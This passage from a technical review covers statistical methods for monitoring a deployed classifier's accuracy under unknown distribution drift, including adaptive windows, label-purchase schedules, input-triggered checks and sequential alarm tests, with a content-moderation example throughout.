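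In the first of Han and colleagues' two examples, the distribution changed K periods ago and has been constant since. The error is then of order σ/√B_K + 1/B_K, where σ is the standard deviation of a single label and B_K is the number of labels since the change. Apart from the logarithm, a monitor could achieve the same error by discarding everything from before the change.

The second example is bounded drift with one label per period. The method reaches the optimal Δ^(1/3) rate, up to logarithms, without knowing Δ.

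But the constants are large. In the policy-change example, the explicit bound in the appendix guarantees an error of at most 0.40 with 90% probability, which is hardly better than always answering 1/2. An intermediate step of the proof gives a bound of 0.24 with 93% probability. These guarantees also require δ′ = 0.1/18 and M = 1. With those settings, the monitor would have used three periods and reported 0.70.

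For bounded drift with Δ = 10⁻⁷ and ten million labels, the explicit bound on the adaptive method's error is about 18 percentage points, with 90% probability. If Δ were known, a monitor could guarantee an error of at most 0.9 points with the same probability. The adaptive method's actual error may be much smaller than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### How arbitrary the shift can be

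According to the paper's abstract, the method handles "unknown and potentially arbitrary" shift. This is true in that the inequality holds for any sequence of distributions, one per period. But it only guarantees an error close to the best window's bound, which can be too large to be useful.

If a coin toss at each step sets accuracy to 0 or 1, and each step is a period with one label, then a window of one label has a noise bound of 1. Longer windows nearly always include steps with the opposite accuracy, so their bias bound is 1. Except after a long run of identical tosses, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most some multiple of 1, which is true of any estimate. The method therefore doesn't contradict the proof that no monitor can guarantee an error below 1/4 under arbitrary change.

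If the coin tosses move accuracy only between 0.8 and 1.0, the bias bound is 0.2 for any long window, so the guarantee is better. The error depends on how far accuracy has recently moved, and the monitor doesn't need that amount as an input in advance.

With many labels per period, the bound is useful even if accuracy changes completely from one period to the next. In the table above, the latest period alone has a noise allowance of 0.06, whatever happened before it. This works because the theorem still assumes that there is no drift within a period, so all labels from a period come from a single distribution.

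If the platform uses days as periods and its policy changes at noon, the model's accuracy may be 0.90 on half of that day's labels and 0.60 on the other half. The average is then 0.75, while the true accuracy that evening is 0.60. No choice of k corrects this, because every window includes the whole day. Shorter periods reduce the problem but contain fewer labels, and with one label per period the coin-toss stream is possible again.

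### Doubling windows and wavelets

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, had already solved the more general problem of learning a classifier, which Hanneke and Yang had posed as an open question in 2019. Their algorithm gets one example per step. It never estimates the drift and only tests whether a longer window is likely to help. It starts with a window of size r = 1, containing the latest example, and doubles r until the averages over the last r and the last 2r examples differ by more than a threshold of order 1/√r. It then uses the last r examples.

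A monitor has to compare the two averages only for the deployed classifier, whereas learning requires them to be close for every classifier under consideration. Doubling the window length also means that the monitor has to consider only 24 windows for ten million labels, instead of ten million. Because the drift is unknown, the guarantee includes a factor that depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length, which is smaller than the factor in the inequality above. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, apart from this factor, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order than theirs, even if it is given a bound on how far each earlier distribution is from the current one.

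Not relying on Δ can even be an advantage when changes cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal show that on such a stream, their algorithm keeps lengthening its window and, with enough data, reaches an error of order Δ. A method that assumes the worst case for that Δ guarantees only an error of order Δ^(1/3).

The algorithm's threshold is cautious, though. With standard constants for right-or-wrong labels and δ = 0.1, a monitor would need about 13,500 labels after accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.60 before the algorithm shortened its window, assuming the averages match their expected values. The threshold also uses the same worst-case noise bound for a model with 99% accuracy as for one with 50%. The allowance based on measured variance improves on this.

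The third method uses no window at all. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, apply wavelet denoising, an established technique in signal processing. In its simplest form, with Haar wavelets, it has three steps:

1. Rewrite the sequence of labels as an overall average plus a set of coefficients, each proportional to the difference between the averages of two neighbouring blocks. The blocks have lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on.
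2. Move every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those smaller than this amount to zero, since they are probably noise.
3. Convert the remaining coefficients back into a sequence and read off its last value.

With Haar wavelets, the error bound is similar to that of the doubling algorithm, up to logarithmic factors. Other wavelets may do better because they can represent trends. If accuracy falls steadily, an average of old labels always lags behind, but a wavelet suited to straight lines can describe the decline with a few coefficients. Baby and colleagues prove a bound that is small when few coefficients matter, but they give no specific case in which it provably beats the Haar bound, and for some wavelets it can be worse. One family, CDJV wavelets, has a fallback guarantee.

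The method also reduces the number of training runs needed for a classifier from about log n to one, for n examples. This doesn't help a monitor, which trains nothing. Using the method requires knowing the noise level, but the standard deviation of right-or-wrong labels is at most 1/2.

For monitoring, a bound on the average error over a whole deployment is more useful. Baby and colleagues show that any method with a bound like the Haar one has a mean absolute error of order (V_T/T)^(1/3), up to logarithms, where V_T is the total drift. They note that this result also covers both earlier methods. A monitor that receives every label can therefore reach the best possible rate without knowing Δ or V_T.

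### When the monitor has to buy its labels

All of these results assume a steady supply of labels. A monitor that requests few labels must adapt both how many old labels it averages and when it requests new ones.

The monitor can still adapt the window if it requests labels at equal intervals. At query rate Q, it can treat each request as one period, and accuracy changes by at most Δ/Q between requests. The error is then of order (Δ/Q)^(1/3), up to logarithms. This is the best possible trade-off between labels and error, and the monitor doesn't need to know Δ to achieve it. At Δ = 10⁻⁷ and a query rate of 1%, the best window has an error of at most about two percentage points, and an adaptive window matches that up to constant and logarithmic factors.

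But the monitor does need Δ to decide how many labels to buy. For a fixed price per label, the query rate that minimises the combined loss is of order Δ^(1/4). Without Δ, a monitor would have to adjust its purchases to what it observes, buying fewer labels when accuracy seems stable, and it could miss a change that happens between purchases.

Suppose that after a period of constant accuracy, the monitor waits g steps without collecting labels. On one stream accuracy stays the same, and on another it falls by Δ per step from the start of the wait. The monitor has the same labels in both cases, so unless the inputs distinguish the streams, it reports the same estimate. By the end of the wait the true accuracies differ by gΔ, so the error is at least gΔ/2 on one of the streams. To keep the error within ε at every step, the monitor can wait at most 2ε/Δ steps, and it can't calculate that limit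 without knowing Δ.

The average error can also be large. Suppose a monitor doubles its wait after every calm batch, starting with 10,000 posts. After ten doublings it waits 10.24 million posts, about as long as all its earlier waits together. If accuracy starts falling from 0.90 by 10⁻⁷ per post at the beginning of this wait, accuracy reaches zero before the wait ends, while the monitor still reports 0.90. The mean absolute error over the deployment is about 0.25. The fixed schedule of 400 labels every 250,200 posts would have kept it below 0.05.

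A more careful monitor might never wait longer than 1% of the time it has already run before querying again. One missed change would then add at most 0.01 to the average error, and the query rate would still tend to zero while the stream is stable. After detecting a first change, the monitor could return to querying frequently from then on. This approach looks promising, but it doesn't prove that such a monitor can reach a loss of order Δ^(1/4) without Δ as an input.

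None of the works cited here settles that question. The oracle inequality requires a label in every period, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that skips some. The method in Hanneke, Kanade and Yang's 2015 paper on drifting targets adapts to unknown drift, but it assumes that a perfect classifier exists. MLDemon varies its waiting time, but it uses Δ to limit how far it extends the wait.

### Choosing a schedule first and calculating Δ

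A platform that doesn't know Δ can use the formulas for periodic querying in reverse to find the fastest drift its schedule can handle. Ginart and colleagues let the user choose any two of n, α, ε and Δ and calculate the other two, except for the pair n and ε, since each determines the other.

The table extends the earlier example, a query rate of 1%, to other tolerances. The last column assumes 1,000 posts an hour.

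| Tolerance ε | Labels per batch | Fastest drift per step | Accuracy points per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1,350 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 |
| 0.05 | 6,640 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 51,800 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.08 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, moderators check 240 posts a day on average, and the guarantee covers a change of up to 1.6 points a month. If the platform only needs to limit the expected error, it can use the same number of labels in batches of 400. The schedule then allows drift of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or 45 points a month.

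A high Δ isn't much use by itself. With batches of 35 labels and a query rate of 7%, the formulas allow drift of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per step, over 10,000 times the rate in the table's 0.05 row. But, as noted earlier, batches this small only guarantee a tolerance of about 0.44.

The calculated Δ is also a condition rather than an estimate of the stream's drift. The error stays within ε if drift is no faster than Δ. The labels can sometimes show that this condition is false. On the 0.05 schedule, the condition limits the change in accuracy between consecutive batches to 1.5 points, and the difference between two batch averages has a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. If two consecutive averages differ by more than about four points, drift was almost certainly faster than assumed.

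Similar averages don't prove that drift is slow enough, because accuracy may have fallen and recovered during the month between batches. The platform needs some other reason to believe it is. Ginart and colleagues suggest that historical trends can sometimes provide an upper limit on drift.

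## Using unlabelled inputs to decide when to buy labels

The monitor still receives every post for free between label purchases. Many unfamiliar posts are a reason to check the classifier, while a long run of familiar ones suggests that the check can wait. A monitor could therefore buy labels only when the inputs look unusual, instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Request-and-Reverify

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposes a two-stage detector of this kind. The first stage needs no labels. One version tests whether the classifier's confidence has fallen, and another compares each input feature in an older and a newer window. If the first stage finds a change, the second buys labels from around that time and tests whether the change is real. If it is, the system retrains the classifier. The second stage can reject a false alarm, but it can't catch a change that the first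 stage missed.

Ginart and colleagues adapt the idea to monitoring, where the classifier stays fixed. Their detector computes G_t, the distance between a summary of the inputs at the last label batch and the same summary of the latest n inputs. The summary can be as simple as the classifier's confidence. When G_t reaches a threshold φ, the monitor buys n labels and uses their average as its new estimate. Otherwise it buys none and keeps its last estimate.

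In the ideal case, the classifier is always right before some step and always wrong from then on, and the signal is 1 at that step and 0 at every other. With any threshold between 0 and 1, the monitor buys a single batch of labels, starting at that step. Over ten million posts, it could buy just 400 labels and have an error lasting at most 400 steps. The periodic schedule from the running example, which buys labels in batches of 400, would buy about 16,000 and might not start its next batch until almost 250,000 posts after the drop in accuracy.

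### A slow stream on which the policy fails

This policy's worst-case loss stays above a positive constant however small Δ is, whatever the detector and threshold (Theorem 4.1, part (iii)). The proof uses a stream with four stages.

1. Over about 1/Δ steps, the inputs drift until every post is a copy of one post, χ. The correct answer to any given post doesn't change.
2. The stream stays like this until both of the detector's windows contain only copies of χ.
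3. Over another 1/Δ steps, only the correct answer to χ changes. A coin toss has decided in advance whether the classifier ends up always right or always wrong.
4. Nothing changes after that.

From the end of the second stage, the detector compares the same data at every step, so its signal is constant. If that constant is at least φ, the monitor buys every label and its loss is at least c, the price of a label. If the constant is below φ, the monitor buys no labels and its estimate can't depend on the coin. Its absolute error then averages 1/2 over the two outcomes. In the decision problem with ρ ≥ 1/2, its verdict is wrong for one of the outcomes, which costs at least 1 − ρ, or (1 − ρ)/2 on average. In a long deployment the first three stages hardly count, so for both risks

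L ≥ min{c, (1 − ρ)/2}.

(The printed lemma gives 1 − ρ, but its proof supports only (1 − ρ)/2.) With c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.85, the bound is 0.075. At Δ = 10⁻⁷, periodic querying can keep its loss below 0.021, and slower drift lowers that figure.

The detector's reference data determines which of the two failures occurs. In the version by Ginart and colleagues, the reference moves forward with each label batch. The two windows end up identical, so the distance between them is zero and a monitor with any positive threshold buys no labels. If the reference is a fixed sample of training data, the signal may stay high indefinitely, so the monitor buys every label even after the stream has settled.

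The proof uses a repeated post to remove all random variation from the signal, so that it works for every detector. The same failure can happen on ordinary streams, as in the earlier example of a policy change that leaves the posts looking the same. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show it on simulated data. On a stream where the answers changed four times while the distribution of inputs stayed the same, both versions of their method bought no labels and missed all four changes.

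### MLDemon's compromise

MLDemon uses the inputs only to decide whether to extend a scheduled wait. It works as follows.

1. The monitor buys n labels and waits for the scheduled αn steps.
2. After each new batch, it records how much the batch average has changed since the previous one and how far apart the detector places the two batches' inputs. It adds this pair to a linear regression that predicts changes in accuracy from the signal.
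3. At the end of the scheduled wait, it calculates two probabilities that its estimate is still within ε of the true accuracy. One, p_L, comes from the number and age of the labels. The other, p_D, comes from the regression's forecast error.
4. It combines them into a single probability p. If p is at least 1 − ε, it waits one more step and checks again. Otherwise it buys the next batch.

The regression relies on what Ginart and colleagues call the linear detection condition. For any two windows S and S′,

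|µ(S) − µ(S′)| = w g(S, S′) + noise,

where µ(S) is the average accuracy over the window, g is the detector's distance, w is an unknown constant and the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The prior q is the probability, chosen in advance, that the condition holds in this deployment. The equation predicts the size of a change but not its direction, so only labels can show whether accuracy rose or fell. It is best read as an approximation, since its left side is never negative and Gaussian noise can be. The worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on it.

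The combined probability is

p = q × p_L p_D / (p_L p_D + (1 − p_L)(1 − p_D)) + (1 − q) p_L.

The first term covers the case where the condition holds and both sources count, and the second covers the case where it fails and only the labels count. With ε = 0.05, q = 0.8 and p_D = 0.99, the monitor waits while the labels are fresh enough that p_L = 0.8, because p is 0.958. Once the labels have aged to p_L = 0.5, p is 0.892 and it buys new labels.

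The monitor needs many batches before it can rely on the regression. With three recorded pairs, p_D reaches 0.99 only if the tolerance is about 64 times the forecast's standard error. With twelve pairs, 3.2 times is enough. Collecting twelve pairs takes about eleven weeks on the 6,640-label schedule. Until the regression has enough data, MLDemon behaves much like periodic querying.

Anyone implementing the algorithm should check the formula for p_D. The printed formula gives the probability that the error is larger than the tolerance, but the proofs use the probability that it is within the tolerance. The formula also leaves out the predicted change, w times the signal, so a high signal can shorten the wait only by increasing the forecast error. Subtracting the predicted change from the tolerance would be a natural way to include it.

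### How many labels the inputs can save

MLDemon's worst-case rate is no better than periodic querying's, but its best-case query rate can be lower. For the estimation problem with q below 1 − ε and small Δ, Theorem 4.3 bounds MLDemon's query rate on the most favourable stream between 3/13 and 9/19 of periodic querying's (23% to 47%).

These fractions come from the length of the wait. The scheduled wait is 0.3ε/Δ steps, and according to the proof, the longest possible extension is between ε/(3Δ) and ε/Δ. When Δ is small, buying the batch takes a negligible part of the cycle, so the longest extension makes the cycle 0.633/0.3 or 1.3/0.3 times as long. This reduces the query rate to 9/19 or 3/13 of its original value.

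However, most of this saving comes from recalculating p_L at every step, not from the inputs. The proof for periodic querying allows staleness of up to 2ε/3, but the scheduled wait uses only about 0.3ε. The recalculation lets MLDemon use the remaining allowance even if it ignores the detector. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running example, with ε = 0.05, Δ = 10⁻⁷ and a perfect detector (p_D = 1).

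| Monitor | Longest wait (steps) | Query rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic querying | 150,000 | 4.2% |
| MLDemon, detector ignored (q = 0) | 323,000 | 2.0% |
| MLDemon, q = 0.5 | 340,000 | 1.9% |
| MLDemon, q = 0.9 | 388,000 | 1.7% |

Periodic querying could achieve the reduction from 4.2% to 2.0% by waiting longer. At q = 0.9, a perfect detector saves about another sixth of the labels. This extra saving disappears if q stays fixed while Δ and ε shrink, because the chance that the detector is wrong, 1 − q, becomes much larger than the permitted failure rate ε. Nearly all the confidence then has to come from the labels, and the ratio to periodic querying tends to 9/20 with or without the detector.

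For the decision problem, the theorem gives a much smaller ratio, of order Δ^(1/4). But its proof uses only the margin between the estimate and the threshold, so this result does not depend on the inputs either.

In the last part of the theorem, p_L falls towards zero as labels age, and p then falls to q or lower. If q is below 1 − ε, this eventually forces a purchase. If q is at least 1 − ε and the regression has no forecast error, p never falls far enough, and the monitor may never buy another label. Ginart and colleagues call this behaviour dangerous, but they recommend setting q to exactly 1 − ε.

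The printed algorithm also ends the wait when staleness, plus an allowance for drift during the next batch, reaches ε, a safeguard that the proof leaves out. In the estimation problem, this forces a purchase within about ε/Δ steps for any q, or about 490,000 steps in the running example. An implementation should keep this safeguard. Suppose changes in slang have driven both the signal and the accuracy for a year, and the regression fits well. The platform then starts to change its rules, but the inputs barely change, so MLDemon waits longer at the wrong time. With the safeguard, accuracy can move by only about five points before the next batch, provided the drift bound holds.

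### What would make the inputs sufficient

A stronger assumption can link the labels to the inputs. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy by matching each new input to similar inputs from the previous period, then matching those to earlier inputs, until it reaches the original labelled data. The new input inherits the labels at the end of this chain. When the inherited labels differ too much, the method buys labels for the most uncertain inputs.

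The assumption is that the probabilities of the answers change between periods only in proportion to how far the inputs move. A post that occurs in both periods hasn't moved, so its correct answer can't change. This rules out a rewritten moderation policy, which could change the correct answer for the same post. Even under this assumption, the bound on the error adds up the movement in every period since the original labels, so it grows linearly if the inputs keep moving at a steady rate. Koebler and colleagues give this growth as a reason to buy new labels.

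Using inputs to choose which posts to label can also bias the accuracy estimate. Using them only to choose when to label avoids this problem. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of ordinary posts and 60% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the stream. Its accuracy is 91.5%, but a monitor that labels only unusual posts and takes a plain average would estimate 60%.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias. Its system uses signs of drift to decide how many posts to label, then picks them uniformly at random from a recent window. It uses the labels to calculate an upper bound on the window's error rate. If the detector misses a change, the system may buy too few labels, which makes the bound looser but still valid. However, the bound applies to the average over the window, so it can lag behind the current error rate.

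### How much sooner an input trigger can raise an alarm

Inputs can also reduce the time it takes to detect a sudden change. Yanze Cao calculates by how much in a November 2026 preprint, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. The preprint is unreviewed. Cao discloses using large language models to develop ideas for the proofs, including one for a lower bound, and reports having verified every step.

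The monitor should raise an alarm when the classifier's error rate exceeds τ = 1 − ρ. At an unknown time, a single abrupt change raises the error rate to r, which is above τ. The monitor has to satisfy two conditions:

- **False alarms:** as long as the error rate stays at or below τ, the probability of an alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A, however the inputs change. With A = 10⁶, that is at most 1% in the first 10,000 posts.
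- **Label budget:** on data from before the change, the expected number of labels in the first K steps is at most bK plus a constant. Nothing limits purchases after the change.

The main result sets b = c/log A. Here c is a constant that determines the label budget, not the price of a label. The delay is the expected time from the change to the alarm, for the worst possible timing of the change and the worst history before it. The remaining quantity is

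h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)),

the average evidence in one label that the error rate is r rather than τ. For any rule that decides when to buy from its label history alone, the delay is at least

(1/h(r) + 1/c) log A,

apart from terms that grow more slowly than log A. The first part, log A/h(r), is the time needed to collect enough evidence even with every label. The second part equals 1/b and is the wait for the next label. If a monitor labels every hundredth post, a change just after a purchase goes unnoticed for 99 posts. More flexible timing doesn't help, because the rule learns nothing new between labels.

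The false-alarm condition has to limit false alarms in the early steps, not just require a long enough average time before one. Cao gives the counterexample of a procedure that raises an alarm immediately with probability 1 − b and otherwise buys every label. It would be useless in practice, but it keeps to the budget on average, avoids the extra wait, and has rare long runs that make its average time to a false alarm long enough.

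An input trigger can legitimately avoid the wait. In Cao's model, the inputs are Gaussian, and their mean shifts by a fixed amount when the error rate rises. The monitor divides the stream into blocks. If the average input in one block is unusually far from the old mean, the monitor buys every label in the next block. It uses only labels to decide whether to raise the alarm. The delay is then log A/h(r) to leading order, so the trigger saves at least about 1/b steps.

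This guaranteed saving can be small. With τ = 0.15, r = 0.20 and A = 10⁶, collecting the evidence takes about 1,530 posts. A budget of 0.16%, the rate of the 400-label schedule, adds a wait of 625 posts, which is less than 40 minutes at 1,000 posts an hour. The saving over actual label-history rules may be much larger, because it is unknown whether any such rule can reach the lower bound.

If the inputs keep the same distribution and remain independent from step to step, the lower bound applies to every rule, even those that use the inputs. Cao therefore proposes a hybrid that spends part of the budget on the input trigger and the rest on a rule that uses only label history. When the inputs shift with the error rate, the leading term of the hybrid's delay is still log A/h(r). When only the answers change, the hybrid has an additional delay proportional to 1/b_L, where b_L is the label-history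 rule's share of the budget.

Cao's experiments with a model of commuting times, built on US census survey data, show both failures described in the proof against Request-and-Reverify. When the error rate rose without a change in the inputs, the trigger alone raised no alarm within 200,000 steps in any of 500 runs at a budget of 0.2%. The label-history rule missed the change in two runs, and the hybrid missed it in 49. After a harmless shift from Californian to Alaskan data, the trigger bought about 99.98% of all labels because it kept comparing the new inputs with the old ones.

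A platform can therefore use free inputs to delay buying labels when accuracy is stable, or to buy them sooner when a harmful change is visible, but it must still buy some labels however normal the inputs look. It can keep its periodic schedule and buy extra batches when a detector flags a change in the inputs, with at most as many extra labels as scheduled ones. This at most doubles its label costs, and the scheduled labels keep their guarantee even if the detector is useless. If the detector works, the platform can check a sudden visible change at once instead of waiting up to ten days for the next batch.

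## Alarms and running averages that need no drift bound

Every guarantee so far on current accuracy has needed a limit on how fast the data drift. A platform can avoid that assumption if it instead estimates the classifier's average accuracy since launch, or uses an alarm that rarely sounds without cause. Both are possible under any shift, even on the coin-toss streams where every estimate of current accuracy fails.

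### The average since launch

Suppose the monitor buys each label with probability Q, using a fresh random draw at every step. Let z_t be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. After T steps, the monitor estimates the average error rate as

(1/T) Σ a_t z_t / Q.

Each mistake it finds counts 1/Q times, to make up for those it misses by not checking. The draw is independent of the post, so each term has an expected value of exactly 1 − µ_t, and one minus the estimate is an unbiased estimate of average accuracy. This holds for any sequence of distributions fixed in advance, because the proof doesn't depend on how one distribution relates to the next.

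The variance of each term is at most 1/Q, so the standard error is at most 1/√(QT). With Q = 1% and T = 100,000, this bound is 3.2 percentage points. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of the time, the standard error is about one point, because fewer terms are nonzero.

The posts to be labeled must be chosen at random. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of posts on weekdays and 85% at weekends, and the moderators, who work only on weekdays, label only weekday posts. The accuracy measured from their labels will be 95%, but if posts are spread evenly over the week, the true average is 92.1%.

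The platform sometimes needs only the average, for example to estimate how many wrong decisions the classifier makes in a year. At 1,000 posts an hour and an error rate of 10%, that total is 876,000. By labelling 1% of posts at random, the platform can estimate it with a standard error of about 9,400, without knowing anything about the drift.

But the average can hide a large drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 95% for 90,000 posts and then 50% for 10,000, the average is still 90.5%, although the classifier is now doing no better than a coin toss. If the platform set a warning threshold of 85%, the average would take about 25,700 posts after the drop to reach it, or just over a day. If the drop came after a full year at 95%, it would take 2.5 million posts, or 104 days.

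Restarting the average every week shortens this delay, and a 1% sample of the week's 168,000 posts still gives about 1,680 labels. The result is the average accuracy for the week, which can differ by almost any amount from accuracy at the end of the week unless drift is bounded. With a bound of Δ = 10⁻⁷, the gap is at most 0.84 points.

### Alarms that allow constant checking

A platform that only wants a warning can use a statistical test, but it has to correct for repeated checking. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once has a much higher chance when run after every label. Splitting the 5% among all the checks fixes this, but it makes the test slow to raise an alarm because it ignores how similar consecutive checks are.

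*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The method has three steps.

1. Before release, it uses held-out labels to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate, which fails with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new label, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. The probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ_T.
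3. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen by the user.

If the average error rate never exceeds the original one by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof requires independent draws but no limit on how much the distribution changes between them. Podkopaev and Ramdas use empirical-Bernstein confidence sequences for drifting data because the tightest bounds they consider for small samples assume a constant error rate.

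The labels may arrive late, and the user can set a fixed threshold instead of comparing with the original error rate. However, the alarm still depends on the average error since launch, so a long good record can delay the alarm just as it delays a rise in the average.

### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the error rate at each step instead of the average. Their method treats monitoring as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is above a threshold τ = 1 − ρ. After each label, it multiplies its wealth by

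1 + λ(z_t − τ),

where λ is the size of the bet, at least 0 and less than 1/τ. The monitor must choose λ before it sees the label. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ.

If the error rate is at most τ at every step, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened before. By Ville's inequality, wealth that can't go below zero and isn't expected to grow has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. This gives the false-alarm guarantee, which holds under any shift that keeps the error rate at or below τ, even if the posts aren't independent.

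With τ = 0.1, λ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. A mistake multiplies wealth by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 0.1, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Three mistakes in a row at the start would raise wealth to about 22 and set off the alarm, but at that error rate the chance of this is one in a thousand.

If the true error rate is 0.3, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

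0.3 log 2.8 + 0.7 log 0.8 ≈ 0.153

per label. It has to reach log 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 20 labels, or slightly more because the last factor usually overshoots.

A false alarm can mean different things for the betting test and the confidence sequence. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 10,000 posts and then 15% for the next 5,000. The average over all 15,000 is 8.3%, so an alarm would be false for a test of whether the average exceeds 10%. The same alarm would be correct for the betting test, because the current error rate is above 10%.

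### What fast detection requires

The false-alarm guarantee allows any shift, but a guarantee on speed needs assumptions about the shift. Timans and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 gives a worst-case delay of order

(log(1/δ) + s)/(λd).

The proof assumes a single change after step s. Until then the error rate is at most τ, and from then on it is exactly τ + d, where d is a positive constant. This excludes gradual drift, repeated changes and recovery. The bet λ must also be fixed and small enough for log(1 + x) to be close to x.

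The approximation is already inaccurate at a bet of λ = 2. With d = 0.2 and a change at the start, it gives a delay of 7.5 labels, compared with about 20 in the calculation above. A monitor with an unsuitable bet can also miss a violation altogether. At an error rate of 0.15, which is above the threshold, a monitor that always bets λ = 2 loses wealth on average and has an over 60% chance of never raising an alarm. The best fixed bet for that error rate is about 0.56, and even with that bet an alarm takes around 245 labels. The excess over the threshold is a quarter as large as at an error rate of 0.3, but detecting it takes more than twelve times as many labels.

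Because of the s in the formula, a long good record delays this alarm too. If the error rate is 0.05 for the first 1,000 labels, a monitor with λ = 2 loses nearly all its wealth. When the error rate then rises to 0.3, the monitor must first regain that wealth, so the alarm takes about 1,070 labels instead of 20.

Timans and colleagues reduce the problem by setting λ from earlier labels. Their rule bets nothing while the observed error rate is below the threshold, so the monitor keeps its wealth. But in the same example, the observed rate over the whole record would take about 250 labels to rise above 0.1. They therefore also use a sliding window of recent labels, and note that this can increase false alarms. The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of the bet. If the monitor also drops old factors from its wealth, it effectively starts a new test at every step, and Ville's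 inequality no longer limits the total risk of a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a monitor that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does, which makes the average time to a false alarm at least 1/δ. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* includes a simple detector of this kind that resets wealth to 1 before a bet whenever it has fallen below 1. With an alarm level of 10⁶, it takes about 90 labels to detect a rise in the error rate to 0.3, no matter how long the model performed well beforehand. But the risk of a false alarm now grows with time, so the monitor can no longer keep it below 5% forever.

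*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also studies a single lasting change from one distribution to another. The expected delay in detecting the change again depends inversely on how much the change raises the model's expected loss.

Without an assumption of this kind, the test may have almost no power. If a fresh coin toss sets the error rate to 0 or 0.2 at each step, the result can't be told apart from a constant error rate of 0.1, as noted earlier, and for that constant rate the alarm probability is at most 5%. So the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding, although the error rate is above the threshold on about half of all steps. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies a false-alarm guarantee.

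An alarm is evidence that the error rate exceeded τ at some point, but accuracy may have recovered since. To estimate current accuracy after an alarm, the platform still needs recent labels and some limit on drift.

### Testing with fewer labels

Timans and colleagues' test receives the correct answer after every prediction. A monitor that buys only some labels can use the factor

1 + λa_t(z_t − τ),

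which leaves wealth unchanged when it doesn't buy. This is the factor behind the false-alarm control in the budgeted monitor described earlier. If the monitor decides whether to buy before it sees the post, the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Detection takes longer in proportion. At a query rate of 1%, 20 labels take about 2,000 posts, or two hours on the platform with 1,000 posts an hour.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* gets more information from each label by using a second model. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled posts and a larger number of unlabelled ones. The second model supplies artificial labels for all of them. The estimated error rate for the step is

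η × (artificial error rate on the unlabelled posts) + (true error rate on the labelled posts) − η × (artificial error rate on the labelled posts),

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

For example, suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 10% of the unlabelled posts. Out of 100 labelled posts, it disagrees with the classifier on 11, and the classifier is wrong on 13. With η = 1, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.12. The two disagreement rates have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is terrible.

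A good second model reduces the noise. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of posts, the second model disagrees with it on 10%, and both happen on 8%. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled posts per step, the best η is about 0.73. The variance then falls from 0.090 to 0.039, which would take about 2.3 labels per step without the second model. If the second model's disagreements were unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the best η would be zero, and η = 1 would roughly double the variance. The monitor can adjust η as it learns how useful the second model is, as long as it uses only data from earlier steps.

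The alarm may speed up by less than the variance suggests, because a single estimate can now fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence bound. The second model helps only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for the looser bound.

The false-alarm guarantee, which the paper calls "assumption-free", holds for any type of shift and any quality of second model. But the method needs independent data and at least one true label per step, drawn from the same distribution as that step's unlabelled posts. It uses these current labels instead of a drift bound. As in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the alarm is based on the average error rate since launch, so it also reacts slowly after a long period of low error.

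### Testing with no new labels

A monitor that receives no labels after release needs an assumption linking inputs to mistakes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They use labelled data to set two thresholds, one that defines a high error and one above which a predicted error triggers a flag. They choose the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping the share of wrong flags below a limit. After release, the monitor tracks the share of flagged inputs with a confidence sequence.

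The second model only has to rank most high errors above most low ones, not predict errors precisely. But the false-alarm guarantee depends on Assumption 4.1, which requires that the proportion of wrongly flagged inputs, averaged over the deployment so far, be no higher than in the original labelled data.

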